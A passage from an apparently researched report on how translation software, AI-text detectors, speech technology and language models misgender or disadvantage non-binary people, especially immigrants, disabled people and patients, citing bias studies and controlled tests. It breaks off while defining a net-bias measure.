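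## How do immigration status and language fluency change the harms?

Immigrants often depend on machine translation, which tends to turn gender-neutral pronouns into "he" or "she". It may therefore misgender a non-binary immigrant in a document that they cannot read well enough to check. In an asylum case, where officials look for inconsistencies, a changed pronoun could make a true account seem false. Many studies have measured gender errors in translation, and translators have reported that other translation errors damaged asylum cases. None of those reports identifies the applicant as non-binary. Software that detects AI-written text has also wrongly flagged many non-native writers, but its effect on those who use non-binary language appears untested.

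### How a sentence acquires a gender

The Bengali sentence *shey ekjon daktar* means that someone is a doctor, and its pronoun, *shey*, doesn't indicate their gender. An English translation needs a subject, so the software has to write "he", "she" or "they". It gives each word a probability based on the text it was trained on. Suppose the probabilities are 70% for "he", 20% for "she" and 10% for "they". Software that always picks the most likely word will write "He is a doctor" every time, even though "he" had a probability of only 70%.

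Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *ChatGPT Perpetuates Gender Bias in Machine Translation and Ignores Non-Gendered Pronouns*, found a similar pattern. On each of ten days, they gave ChatGPT the same 50 Bengali sentences of this form, each with a different occupation. It used "he" every day for 29 occupations, including doctor, and "she" every day for 11, including nurse. For six it wrote "he/she", and for the other four its answer varied. It never used "they". The researchers also tested Farsi, Malay, Tagalog, Thai and Turkish once each, and ChatGPT wrote "he" for 35 to 39 of the 50 occupations and "she" for 8 to 13.

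An extra detail could reverse the guess. When the Bengali sentence mentioned cooking breakfast, the doctor became "she".

ChatGPT made a different error when translating into Bengali. For sentences like "They are a doctor", it always used *tara*, which refers to several people, although *shey* would have been correct and gender-neutral.

Bengali pronouns do not mark gender, so software that translates a non-binary person's Bengali into English can introduce a pronoun that misgenders them. Someone writing in English can use "they" and hope that software keeps it, but a Bengali writer has no equivalent pronoun to put in the original. For someone who moves from Dhaka to London, this misgendering is a new harm rather than a worse form of one they already faced.

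### Neopronouns and local terms

In *What about em?*, Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues (2023) ran 164 English sentences, covering eight sets of pronouns, through Google Translate, Bing and DeepL. Native speakers judged the translations into Danish, Farsi, French, German and Italian. The services copied "xe" and "ey" unchanged about 58% of the time. When they translated one of these neopronouns, they used a gendered pronoun in 56% of cases.

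A person may want translation software to copy their pronoun unchanged, but software often does this badly. One service translated "Olivia found eir ring" into a German sentence that means "Olivia found an Eir ring", which doesn't show that the ring belongs to Olivia.

The researchers also tested *hen*, a newer gender-neutral pronoun in Danish. The three services translated it as "he" in about 72% of cases and never as "they", an obvious English equivalent. The 72% figure comes from only 16 sentences, each translated by all three services.

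A literal translation can misgender people who use different pronouns in different languages. Lauscher and colleagues surveyed 44 people, recruited mostly through LGBTQ+ groups, and found that some used only a gendered pronoun in their native language but a neutral one in English. If a German speaker goes by *er* in German and "they" in English, translating *er* literally as "he" misgenders them.

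Machine translation can handle words for a person's gender worse than it handles pronouns. If it translates a Thai applicant's *kathoey* as "ladyboy", an official will read an insult that the applicant seems to have chosen.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer translation systems still tend to use masculine forms. In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) translated 1,827 sentences about occupations into Spanish and French from Basque, which has no grammatical gender. All the systems they tested favoured masculine forms, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google Translate. Women make up 96.5% of housekeepers in the Basque labour statistics, yet judging by the published bias score, the systems translated housekeepers as masculine in Spanish about 85% of the time. *ConGA* (2026), a guide to labelling gender in translations, reports that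 two language models also mostly used masculine forms for people whose gender the English text did not specify.

The Basque test counted only masculine and feminine forms, so it can't show how often a system would find a neutral wording.

*Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025) tested for neutral answers in translations into English from six languages without gendered pronouns. When a sentence didn't show which of two people the pronoun referred to, Google Translate used "he" 68% of the time and "she" 29%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 used "he" 50% of the time, "she" 32% and "they" 14%. The researchers also counted "one" as the right neutral answer, as in "My daughter and son are working, and one is happy", though few English speakers would use "one" this way about a particular person.

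However, training can change the default. After further training on such sentences, a small open model chose a neutral pronoun in 93% of the cases designed to reveal stereotypes, compared with 2.5% for GPT-4. The small model's general translation quality fell slightly.

*FairTranslate* (Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre, 2025) is the most direct recent test of how language models translate singular "they" from English into French. French marks gender on articles, adjectives and many job titles as well as pronouns. Its speakers have created neutral forms, such as the pronoun *iel*, but don't agree on a standard set. *FairTranslate* tested four open models on 806 sentences whose reference translations used such forms. When simply asked to translate, the models produced neutral forms in between zero and five sentences. The largest model had the best result, 86 sentences, when its instructions described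 the forms and asked for a translation without gender bias.

Two features of the test make the models look worse than they were. In 310 of the 806 sentences, the English contained no clue to gender, so a masculine or feminine translation was a guess but didn't contradict the English. The models also had instructions to use neutral forms only "if explicitly requested". But even if all 86 of the best model's successes came from the other 496 sentences, it would have succeeded in only about 17% of them.

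These models were smaller or older than today's best models, which handle neopronouns well in English when someone states them. The best models might also translate neopronouns well, but the Basque test didn't measure this.

### From the interview to the file

An asylum applicant has to persuade officials that their account is true, and officials compare the applicant's written statements, interview answers and other documents.

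An applicant's own statement is mostly in the first person, and the English "I" has no gender. Third-person pronouns for the applicant appear in what other people and software write about them. For example, a non-binary applicant from Iran might submit letters from two friends. Both letters use the Farsi pronoun *u*, which has no gender, but one describes the applicant's work as an engineer and the other describes them cooking. A translation app could write "he" in the first letter and "she" in the second, so the letters would seem to describe two different people.

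A man or woman could resolve the same mix-up about gender by showing a passport, but a non-binary applicant may have no document that shows their gender accurately. If they are seeking asylum because of persecution over their gender, the contradiction also concerns the central fact of their case.

Similar errors could enter at several points:

| Part of the file | Who or what produces the English | Possible error | Who could notice |
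|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's statement | A translation app or a human translator | The word for the applicant's gender becomes an insult, or their partner's gender changes. | Someone fluent in both languages |
| Letters and messages | A translation app or a human translator | The applicant is "he" in one letter and "she" in another. | Someone fluent in both languages |
| Interview record | Usually a human interpreter | Two interpreters use different pronouns. | The interpreters, or a bilingual person with a recording |
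| Interview summary (UK) | GPT-4o | "They" becomes "he" or "she", or seems to mean several people. | An official who checks the transcript |

All of these errors are plausible, but no public report seems to document one in a non-binary person's case.

The last row describes a tool that the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, fully introduced in April 2026. It uses GPT-4o to summarise asylum interviews. In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing critical of the tool, Alsherif and Deen (2026) report that applicants are not told about it and can't see or correct the summaries. Officials don't have to check a summary against the transcript. In the pilot, 9% of summaries were too flawed to use.

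Kotek and colleagues found that GPT-4o and other models commonly introduced "he" or "she" when rewriting English texts that used "they". Summarising is also a kind of rewriting, so the tool could make the same error when it summarises an interview transcript. The Home Office has not published an equality impact assessment for the tool, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone checked for this error.

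### Translation errors in real cases

The news site Context reported in 2023 that "mixed-up pronouns" were among the everyday translation errors causing trouble in the US asylum system. Its most detailed case is a Brazilian man it calls Carlos, who can't read or write. While in immigration detention in California, he dictated his application to a tablet and used an app to translate it. The version that reached the court had the wrong city and state and put sentences in reverse. A translator who later worked with Carlos thinks these errors led officials to reject his first attempts to get out of detention.

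In other cases, software mistranslated a single word. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes an Afghan woman whose claim failed after software changed "I" to "we". Another woman described abuse by *mi jefe*, which can mean "my father" in colloquial Spanish, but the software translated it as "my boss". According to Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions*, officials initially denied her asylum, but she won after human translators intervened.

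These accounts show that small errors can matter but give little idea of how often they do. Several come from Respond Crisis Translation, which provides human translators and therefore sees the cases that go wrong. One of its translators estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan cases he had worked on. The group writes in *Lost in AI mistranslation* that the resulting "inconsistencies" often lead to denials, but it is unclear how widely US immigration authorities or applicants use the software.

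Human interpreters also make serious mistakes. The UN refugee agency observed asylum interviews in the UK and found interpreting problems in half of them, such as summarising an answer instead of translating it in full (findings published by EIN, an immigration law site). Public Law Project's *Cultural Linguistic and Procedural Barriers* (2026), which analysed 271 UK tribunal decisions along with hearings and interviews, lists errors of dialect and interpretation that changed the outcome of a case. Such errors can count against the applicant because interpreters often change between hearings, the recorded testimony changes with them, and the Home Office treats the difference as the applicant's inconsistency (Shehadeh, 2026).

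Replacing software with human interpreters would therefore not remove the risk to a non-binary applicant. An interpreter can ask which pronoun the applicant uses but may not think to, and the applicant may be afraid to answer in front of a stranger from their own community.

### Why nobody notices a wrong pronoun

An applicant who speaks only one language can't check the translation, and neither can an official who speaks only the other. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) cites evidence that awkward wording affects people's trust in machine translation more than errors of meaning do.

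Officials who distrust odd wording in translations pose a particular problem for non-binary people. They could accept a wrong "he", which usually sounds natural, and question a correct "xe", which may look like a typing error.

People who depend most on translation are often the least able to catch its errors, which makes the harm worse. A bilingual friend can help, but only if the applicant has told that friend they are non-binary.

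### Gender markers on documents

Official papers can also introduce contradictions about a person's gender. A US executive order of January 2025 directed that passports, visas and similar documents show the holder's sex as male or female, regardless of gender identity. That November, the Supreme Court allowed the government to enforce the passport rule while a legal challenge continued. The immigration agency, USCIS, updated its policy manual in April 2025 to recognise only two sexes and to rely on the birth certificate issued at or nearest to birth. Under the manual, a wrong or missing answer about sex is not enough by itself to deny an application, but it can cause delays.

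The UK has not offered passports with an X for people who are neither male nor female, and its Supreme Court upheld that policy in December 2021.

A non-binary person from a country that offers an X gender marker could therefore have a passport marked X, US papers marked M and a translated letter that refers to them as "she". The three documents would be inconsistent even though only the letter contains a translation error.

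Non-binary people don't always want an accurate gender marker. Reia, Leach and Li (2025), in *Trans Digital Rights*, point out that staying invisible in official data can be a deliberate strategy for gender-diverse people whose rights are under threat. Someone applying for a work visa might prefer an M because it attracts no questions. But people who seek asylum because of their gender have to disclose it to win their case.

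### Non-native writers and AI detectors

Fluency can also affect how software classifies a person's writing. Many detectors of AI-written text measure how predictable each word is, since language models tend to produce predictable text. People writing in a second language often rely on common words and phrases, so a detector may wrongly flag their work as AI-written.

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 human-written essays from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled about 61% as AI-written, but they made few such errors on essays by American eighth-graders. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the error rate fell to about 12%, which supports the explanation that detectors mistake predictable wording for AI writing. These detectors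 are now old, and current ones may do better.

A false accusation could hurt any student's grade. It could also threaten an international student's right to remain in the country if their visa depends on staying enrolled.

No study seems to have tested AI detectors on non-native writers who use non-binary language, and the result is hard to predict. Neopronouns are rare words, so they might make an essay less likely to be flagged as AI-written. However, respondents to Dev and colleagues' survey worried that automated grading tools would mark singular "they" and neopronouns as ungrammatical. If a tool did so, a teacher might recognise the pronoun as a deliberate choice in a native speaker's essay but could easily take it for a learner's mistake in a second-language student's essay.

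## How do disability, class, religion and age change the harms?

A disabled non-binary person may depend on a language system that someone else could stop using. Disability is therefore a likely source of compounded harm, but the most direct evidence is a survey of three people who speak through electronic devices. The main hiring experiment on disability tested transgender candidates rather than non-binary ones. Research on class consists mostly of tests of medical advice, which have combined race with homelessness or with being transgender. Religion and age could plausibly compound the harms too, but there are hardly any measurements of this.

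### Dictation and screen readers

Someone who types can write "xe" as easily as "she", but someone who dictates because they can't use a keyboard relies on software to choose the word. A traditional speech recogniser scores each candidate word on how well it fits the sound and how likely it is in the sentence, then multiplies the two scores.

People often pronounce "xe" as "zee". Suppose that "xe" fits the recorded sound ten times as well as "she". In the Wikipedia text that Dev and colleagues counted, "she" was about 1,000 times as common as "xe". If a speech recogniser combined the sound score with those frequencies, it would still favour "she" by about 100 to 1. Newer recognisers don't score sound and word frequency separately, but they also learn from material in which neopronouns are rare.

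Correcting a pronoun by voice is slow because the user has to select it, spell out the replacement and check the result. If 15 pronouns in a letter come out wrong and each correction takes ten seconds, the letter takes two and a half minutes longer. A blind person who dictates may not notice some of the errors. A screen reader, which reads text aloud, could pronounce "xe" and "ze" identically, so a letter with the wrong pronoun would sound right unless the user had it spelled out.

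These failures seem likely, but no study appears to have measured how well dictation software or screen readers handle neopronouns. A German example suggests that such problems can be overestimated. Some German writers put an asterisk, underscore or colon inside a noun to include people of all genders, and critics object that this disrupts screen readers. At a workshop on gender-fair language described in *Es geht um Respekt, nicht um Technologie* (2022), an audience member raised this problem and the participants accepted it. According to the report, a study by Germany's federal monitoring body for accessible technology then found fewer problems than people had assumed.

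### Choosing a voice

A speech-generating device lets people who can't rely on their own speech type a message or select symbols, which it then says aloud in a synthetic voice. In *Lived Experiences of Power and Agency*, Hope, Francis and colleagues (2026) surveyed three non-binary adults who use such devices daily or on most days. They answered eight open questions about their daily lives and identities, spent a week thinking them over, and then answered again.

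One participant chose a voice "based on intelligibility and not identity". Another used a ready-made voice called Scott at a lower pitch. Before their software allowed pitch changes, they had to use a voice that fitted them worse. Participants asked for more gender-neutral and queer voices, and for one that listeners couldn't immediately classify as male or female. One wanted to be able to switch between several voices from moment to moment, which might suit someone whose gender changes over time.

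The available voices also lacked accents that participants wanted. One participant wanted an Appalachian accent, and another a gender-neutral New England one. The Mid-Atlantic Gender Expansive Speech corpus contains recordings of people outside the gender binary, but Hope and colleagues note that it lacks variety in dialect. A device user from Appalachia may therefore have to choose between a voice that suits their gender and one with an accent from their region, and may not find either.

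This harm seems to differ in kind. A man or woman who uses a speech device can usually find a voice labelled with their gender, even if they dislike it. A non-binary person who speaks without a device may be misgendered because of their voice, but no software company chose that voice for them. Only a non-binary person who depends on a device has to speak all day in a voice that a manufacturer made to sound like a man or a woman.

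The participants also saw benefits in their devices. One said the device usually helped them express their identity, and another called theirs better than their "mouth voice", though still bad. Some of their problems could affect any device user, such as noisy places and people who wouldn't wait for them to finish. The survey had three participants and no comparison group, so it can identify harms but can't show how common they are or how much gender adds to them.

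Better voices are technically possible, as Hope and colleagues list recent speech systems that can imitate accents, follow written descriptions of a voice or blend one speaker's voice into another's. But these systems often rely on stereotyped or gendered descriptions, and developers test them for clarity rather than for whether a voice feels like the user's own.

Devices are also starting to use language models to finish people's sentences. If a model changed "they" to "he" or "she", as in Kotek and colleagues' rewriting test, a non-binary user could misgender themselves or a friend out loud.

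### Who is missing from speech datasets

Developers need recordings of non-binary speakers to test whether speech software works for those speakers. In *Queer inclusion in speech datasets*, Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues (2026) audited six English datasets that researchers are likely to use for comparing groups. They counted queer speakers by gender identity alone, so the figures combine transgender and non-binary people and exclude, for example, cisgender gay men.

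| Dataset | Speakers | Gender labels in the data | Queer speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | 94,911 | Four fixed options, including "non-binary" | 0% |
| Casual Conversations v2 | About 5,567 | Five fixed options, including "non-binary" | 1.44% |
| Fairspeech | 593 | Male or female | 0% |
| Edinburgh Accents | 122 | Speakers' own words | 0.82% |
| English Dialects | 120 | Male or female | 0% |
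| L2-ARCTIC | 24 | Male or female | 0% |

Queer speakers make up 0.82% of the Edinburgh dataset, which is one person. The highest share in any of the six datasets is 1.44%, or about 80 people. The audit didn't record disability, but if a quarter of those 80 people were disabled, that dataset would include 20 disabled queer speakers, and some of them would be trans men or trans women who are not non-binary. That is too few people to calculate a reliable error rate.

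Fairspeech had some non-binary participants, but its creators left them out because they had too few recordings and didn't want to show skewed results. That precaution is statistically reasonable, but it also prevents anyone from combining those recordings with others to form a larger group.

The zero for Common Voice is more surprising, because anyone with a microphone and an internet connection can contribute. Sheppard and colleagues point out that identifying openly as queer exposes people to discrimination and surveillance. The dataset also allows only one gender option per person, so a transgender non-binary person has to choose between "transgender" and "non-binary". Some may have contributed without giving their gender, in which case the audit couldn't count them.

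Collecting more recordings is also risky because voices are hard to anonymise, and a disabled speaker with unusual speech may be especially easy to recognise. Someone could also use labelled queer speech to build software that guesses people's gender or sexuality. The Mid-Atlantic corpus has only 14 speakers, recruited through word of mouth and social media, and anyone who wants the recordings must first meet the lead researcher to discuss their plans. This protects the speakers, but the corpus is too small to measure error rates reliably.

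An earlier test could show little because its samples were small. *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2024) compared speech recognition for men and for people who gave their gender as "other", with between 8 and 86 "other" speakers per language. In English, the model Whisper showed no gap, but SeamlessM4T did clearly worse on the "other" speakers. Across both models and five languages, seven of the ten comparisons favoured men, and three showed no gap or slightly favoured the "other" group. The researchers call the analysis exploratory.

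Some speech software also guesses gender from the voice. Sanchez, Ross and Markl (2024), in *Beyond the binary*, reviewed 107 speech technology papers, 12 of them on automatic gender recognition. They argue that systems built on data without trans and non-binary people will predictably harm these people when they use them. If someone speaks through a device, the software would be guessing the gender of a synthetic voice that the person may have chosen only because it was clear.

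### When a system reads a person as non-human

Some people use "it" as their pronoun. Most text uses "it" for things and animals, and calling a person "it" is usually an insult. In "Robin lost its keys", a coreference system might fail to link "its" to Robin. A writing assistant might change "its" to "their", and a toxicity filter might flag a friend's post that correctly calls Robin "it".

Dev and colleagues' respondents had a similar worry about neurodivergent people, such as those with autism or ADHD, who describe themselves in words that others find dehumanising. We can't tell from that example or the mechanism above how often this happens. Kotek and colleagues had eight frequent neopronoun users confirm that a simple search and replace could add neopronouns to their test texts, so at least part of the experiment would be easy to run.

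For some people, gender and neurodivergence are not separate. One participant in the survey by Hope and colleagues gave their gender as "neuroqueer", a word that joins the two. A test that stores gender in one column and disability in another would have to split that answer. A participant also wanted a voice that was "uncanny valley purposefully", meaning almost but not quite human. Speech engineers normally treat that quality as a defect, and a developer who removed it to help users would take away something this person wanted.

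Autistic people have particular reasons to care about how software defines a human. In *I Hadn't Thought About That*, Rizvi, Bolds and colleagues (2025) describe a long history of people comparing autistic people to robots, and of researchers using robots to teach them to behave in more "human" ways. Rizvi, Bolds and colleagues interviewed and surveyed 16 people who make human-like robots and chatbots. Nearly all had overlooked what their products might teach users and other developers about the right way to communicate. The study wasn't about non-binary people, so it supports only half of the respondents' concern.

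The same problem affects writing. In the preface to the 2025 dissertation *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, Rizvi, who is neurodivergent, recalls using simpler language to sound "human" because an AI detector might otherwise flag the text. Simpler wording could make a flag more likely, since the detectors that misjudged non-native writers in 2023 tended to flag predictable prose. A non-binary autistic writer may worry about both their wording and their pronouns, without being able to tell which one caused a flag.

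### Disabled candidates in simulated hiring

In *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested how language models discuss disabled job applicants. They had six models write conversations between two hiring managers about a candidate applying to be a schoolteacher or software developer. The candidate was always called Kiran or Jay, names that people of any gender use, and always had the same age and work experience.

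Of the 47 candidate profiles, one mentioned no identity and the other 46 included blindness, cerebral palsy or autism, alone or with other characteristics. Gender was "man", "woman" or "transgender". In conversations set in India, some candidates were Brahmins, a caste historically associated with authority, and others were Dalits, whom the caste system confined to stigmatised work. Each model wrote five conversations for each combination of profile and job, for a total of 2,820 across all models.

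The researchers then looked for eight kinds of harm. Five were specific to disability, such as treating a disabled adult as helpless. The other three could affect any marginalised group:

- Tokenism values a candidate mainly for making the organisation look diverse.
- "Inspiration porn" presents someone as inspiring because of their identity rather than their work.
- Superhumanization credits someone with extraordinary abilities because of their identity.

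At least one kind of harm appeared in 99.7% of conversations about disabled candidates and 43.3% of those about the candidate with no stated identity. Disabled transgender candidates drew more tokenism (r = 0.19) and more inspirational framing (r = 0.11) than disabled men. These effect sizes are small, since zero would mean no difference and Phutane and colleagues call effects of 0.47 and 0.58 moderate. Caste made a slightly bigger difference, with effects of 0.24 for tokenism and 0.15 for inspirational framing between disabled Dalit and disabled Brahmin candidates.

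In one conversation, GPT-4.1 presented Kiran, a transgender Dalit candidate with cerebral palsy, as significant for the company's diversity but predicted resistance from parents. An employer who read this might praise Kiran and still hire someone else. The study scored what the managers said about candidates, so its results concern representational harm. They don't show whether the same wording causes people to lose out on jobs.

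Phutane and colleagues describe the harms as compounding, and their results offer some support for this. Adding marginalised genders and castes raised the three general harms by 10% to 51% on average, while adding "man" or "Brahmin" raised them by only 6%. But every transgender candidate in the study was also disabled, so the results can't rule out that the two effects simply add together. That would be the case if being transgender increased tokenism by the same amount for non-disabled candidates.

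The scores for the five disability harms show little about whether a second identity adds to the harm, because they were already close to 100% when a profile mentioned a disability and could hardly rise further. The definitions are also strict. A manager's remark that a blind developer can be just as productive with the right tools counts as harmful, on the grounds that it treats disability as something for technology to fix. Some disabled people would agree, while others might be glad that the manager had thought about the tools.

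GPT-5 applied most of the labels after the researchers checked it against their own judgements. The researchers reached moderate agreement with one another only after three rounds of practice. Four experts with lived experience of disability helped refine the definitions.

Four existing abuse-detection tools found almost nothing wrong with any of the conversations. Two of them, Perspective and Detoxify, had wrongly flagged many harmless posts containing reclaimed slurs. A platform using these tools could hide a queer person's joke but allow a paragraph that raises doubts about whether a disabled candidate can do the job.

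The experiment did not include non-binary candidates. "Transgender" was a third option beside "man" and "woman", although many transgender people are men or women. A model may also associate the word with trans women.

### Income, housing and medical advice

Class can make people more dependent on software. Someone who can't afford a doctor may ask a chatbot instead, as several participants in the survey by Hobbs and colleagues did. Fear can have the same effect. *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models* cites figures showing that 16% of LGBTQIA+ people reported discrimination in healthcare and 18% avoided care because they feared mistreatment. These two reasons may overlap rather than add up, since someone who can't afford an appointment would go without one whether or not they feared mistreatment.

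*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a study of class and medical advice by Mahmud Omar and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* (2025). The researchers gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the description of the patient, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes than for those with low or middle incomes.

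Recommending a scan because a patient is rich comes close to allocational harm, though no real patient was involved here. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, the researchers plan to simulate longer clinical conversations and test models in hospitals. The main findings group LGBTQIA+ patients together, so we can't tell from them how the models treated non-binary people.

*LLM-Guided Pain Management* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 1,000 descriptions of patients in acute pain, half of them with cancer. The models often recommended more or stronger opioids for LGBTQIA+ patients. But among patients with cancer, those labelled non-binary received opioid recommendations least often of any group, at 77.2%, compared with 79.5% for patients with no label. They were also the most likely to be recommended milder painkillers like ibuprofen. The gap is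 small, but it is the opposite of the pattern for LGBTQIA+ patients as a whole, so an average across all LGBTQIA+ patients would hide it.

"Non-binary" appears in those results as a label of its own. The combined labels paired race with being unhoused, gay or lesbian, or transgender. For patients without cancer, the odds of an opioid recommendation compared with an unlabelled patient were:

| Patient label | Odds ratio |
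|---|---|
| White and unhoused | 1.61 |
| Black and unhoused | 1.73 |
| White and gay or lesbian | 1.21 |
| Black and gay or lesbian | 1.31 |
| Low income | 0.78 |

An odds ratio above 1 means that the recommendation was more likely. Being Black rather than white multiplied the odds by about 1.07 among unhoused patients and about 1.08 among gay or lesbian patients. These effects are nearly the same, so there is no sign that race interacted more strongly with one identity than with the other. Testing whether race interacted with either identity at all would also require the figures for Black and white patients with no second label.

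Housing made a much bigger difference than race here, and low income had the opposite effect from homelessness. A researcher's conclusion about class would therefore depend on which of the two they used to measure it. It is also unclear which effect is harmful, because more opioids could mean better pain relief or a higher risk of addiction. The models also rated unhoused patients as riskier.

Two studies of mental health referrals disagree. In one, *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 100 cases of patients with digestive complaints. Compared with unlabelled patients, the odds of a mental health referral were 1.50 times as high for Black transgender women, 1.63 times as high for Black unhoused patients and 1.49 times as high for low-income patients. A doctor who followed this advice might treat a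 bowel disease as anxiety.

*Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse. Compared with unlabelled patients, the 12 models tested were 12.2 percentage points less likely to refer Black transgender women, 7.7 points less likely to refer patients experiencing homelessness, and 9.1 points less likely to refer Black patients experiencing homelessness. The gaps shrank when the case descriptions contained clearer diagnostic information, which suggests that models rely on a patient's identity most when the symptoms are ambiguous.

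So models do not consistently send marginalised patients to a psychiatrist. The direction of the effect may depend on the illness, the models or the wording of the question, and a result for Black transgender women may not hold for poor non-binary people. Levartovsky and colleagues acknowledge that testing every combination of characteristics might reveal patterns that their labels missed.

Newer models aren't necessarily better. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated their emergency test with 500 cases. GPT-5's decisions varied by patient label at least as much as those of the older GPT-4o, and it seemed worse on several measures. Stronger models have since replaced both.

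### Writers with little income to lose

Language models can also hurt people financially without making a decision about them. *Precarity and Solidarity* (Lamb, Brown and Grossman, 2024) surveyed 137 professional fiction writers about generative AI. It compared 54 writers who were both queer and disabled with 75 who were one or neither. Non-binary people made up 26% of the first group and 12% of the second.

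The queer and disabled writers had a median annual writing income of $695.50, compared with $3,000 for the others, although the two groups had similar average experience (10.3 and 11.75 years). They were also more likely to call generative AI's effects on writing very negative (72% compared with 52%). Losing $500 a year in fees would take most of the median income in the first group and a sixth of it in the second.

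The income gap existed largely for reasons other than AI, and the survey can't show how much AI has added to it. The comparison group also included writers who were queer but not disabled, or disabled but not queer, so the study can't separate the effect of being both from the effect of being either one alone. Lamb and colleagues recruited through writers' online communities and one author's social media account, and did not report separate results for non-binary writers.

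### Religion

Devinney and colleagues included religion in their 2024 analysis of bias in language models, but no study seems to have compared how a system treats religious non-binary people, non-religious non-binary people and religious men and women.

Religion differs from class or disability because many people assume it conflicts with being queer. The memory experiments by Sternberg and colleagues suggest that such beliefs make people with both identities easier to overlook. A model trained on text by people who hold these beliefs might have trouble answering a devout non-binary Muslim. If the person asked how to join in prayers that separate men and women, the model could disregard their faith by treating it as the problem and suggesting they leave it, or disregard their gender by treating that as the problem and quoting only conservative teaching.

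Religious life can also expose people to more strongly gendered language. Hebrew and Arabic mark gender even on the word for "you", so translating an English message to a non-binary member of a synagogue or mosque into either language would often mean assigning them a gender. A secular Israeli would face the same problem, because it comes from the language rather than the faith. A test that compared only religious and non-religious users could easily mistake an effect of language for an effect of religion.

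### Age

None of the studies in this section gives results for older non-binary people, and participants in surveys about AI are often young or middle-aged. The queer and disabled writers, for instance, had an average age of 38.6. Some experiments on hiring and benefits do vary age.

Including age in a bias audit is not enough to show how age and gender interact. *Large language model bias auditing for periodontal diagnosis using an ambiguity-probe methodology* describes a pilot study in which GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnosed gum disease in invented patients. The patients varied by ethnicity (six groups) and by age, gender, socioeconomic status and access to healthcare (three groups each). The researchers used 42 of the 486 possible combinations, with 14 patients in each age group and 14 in each gender group. This balance is sensible for studying one characteristic at a time, but each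 pairing of age and gender had fewer than five patients on average, and those patients also differed in ethnicity, class and access to care.

*The Medium is the Message* studies how details unrelated to a patient's illness affect models' medical decisions. It covers non-binary patients and, as a separate category, patients who are less skilled with technology. Combining the two categories would not be a reliable way to study older non-binary people, because many 70-year-olds use computers well and some 20-year-olds don't.

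Age could matter most because older people have longer records. Suppose a person comes out as non-binary at 68. Their medical file contains 200 letters that use "he" and a former name, and five that use "they" and the current one. A model that summarises the file may use "he" and the former name because most of the letters do, or flag the file as a mix of two patients' records. A 20-year-old who comes out has far fewer old letters to outweigh the new ones. The older person probably also sees doctors more often, so more people would read the summary.

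Older people may also describe themselves in words that younger queer people now avoid. A filter trained on recent posts could flag a term that someone has used for themselves since the 1970s, and a chatbot could correct them for using it. Researchers could test this prediction, like the one about old records, with existing systems.

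## What do controlled tests of language models show?

A controlled test changes only the identity of the person in a prompt and compares the model's decisions. In the two main tests that include non-binary people, models on average decided slightly more favourably when the prompt called someone non-binary than when it called them a man. One of those tests, from 2026, also published results for each combination of gender and race, which vary widely between models and show no consistent sign that harms compound. Most other tests of combined identities include only men and women. The results also depend on whether a prompt states someone's identity or leaves the model to infer it, and real documents rarely state it.

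### From job applications to prompts

The method behind controlled tests of language models comes from social science, where researchers send employers matching job applications under different names and count the replies. *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites several such experiments, in which applicants with names associated with Black Americans got fewer opportunities than similarly qualified applicants with names associated with white Americans. The method is much easier to use with a language model, because a researcher can change one word and repeat the question thousands of times.

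*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested Claude 2.0 on 70 yes-or-no questions, such as whether to grant someone a work visa, approve their mortgage or offer them a job. "Yes" was always the better answer for the person. Each question had blanks for the person's age (nine values from 20 to 100), race (five groups) and gender (male, female or non-binary). Filling the blanks with every combination produced 9,450 questions.

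The researchers then calculated a discrimination score for each characteristic, using a 60-year-old white man as the baseline. A score of zero means no difference, and a score of +1 would raise a 50% chance of a "yes" to 73%. Women, non-binary people and people who were not white had positive scores, while people over 60 had negative scores. The advantages for non-white and non-binary people were smaller when a name suggested the person's race and gender than when the prompt stated them.

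This design covered every combination, including 70-year-old Black non-binary people, but the analysis had no term for the combination of race and gender. If being Black added 0.5 to the score and being non-binary added 0.4, the analysis would give Black non-binary people a score of 0.9. That score is equivalent to a 71% chance of a "yes" where a white man had 50%, and the analysis would assign it even if Claude had answered "no" for most of them. Tamkin and colleagues released their questions, so anyone could use them to test a newer model and include the missing term.

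### Working out identity from a puzzle

Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, tested whether models stay fair when they have to work out who someone is. They gave 14 models 100 everyday dilemmas. In one, a teacher sees a colleague who is a close friend bullying students, and can either stay silent or report it. Human annotators marked which option was better for the person described, whether or not it was right, so in this case they marked silence as better for the bully.

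Each model first made a decision with no information about anyone's identity. It then decided again for each of four possible people, in two versions of the test. One version stated their identities, such as "man, Asian". The other gave clues from which the model could deduce their identities, such as "A and B have the same gender". The identities combined three genders (man, woman and non-binary) with five groups that the researchers treat as races: Asian, Black, Hispanic, Muslim and white.

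The main measure is net bias:

net bias = favour rate − against rate

The favour rate is the share of decisions originally worse for the person that the model switched to the better option once it knew the person's identity. The against rate is the share of decisions originally better for the person that it then switched to the worse option.

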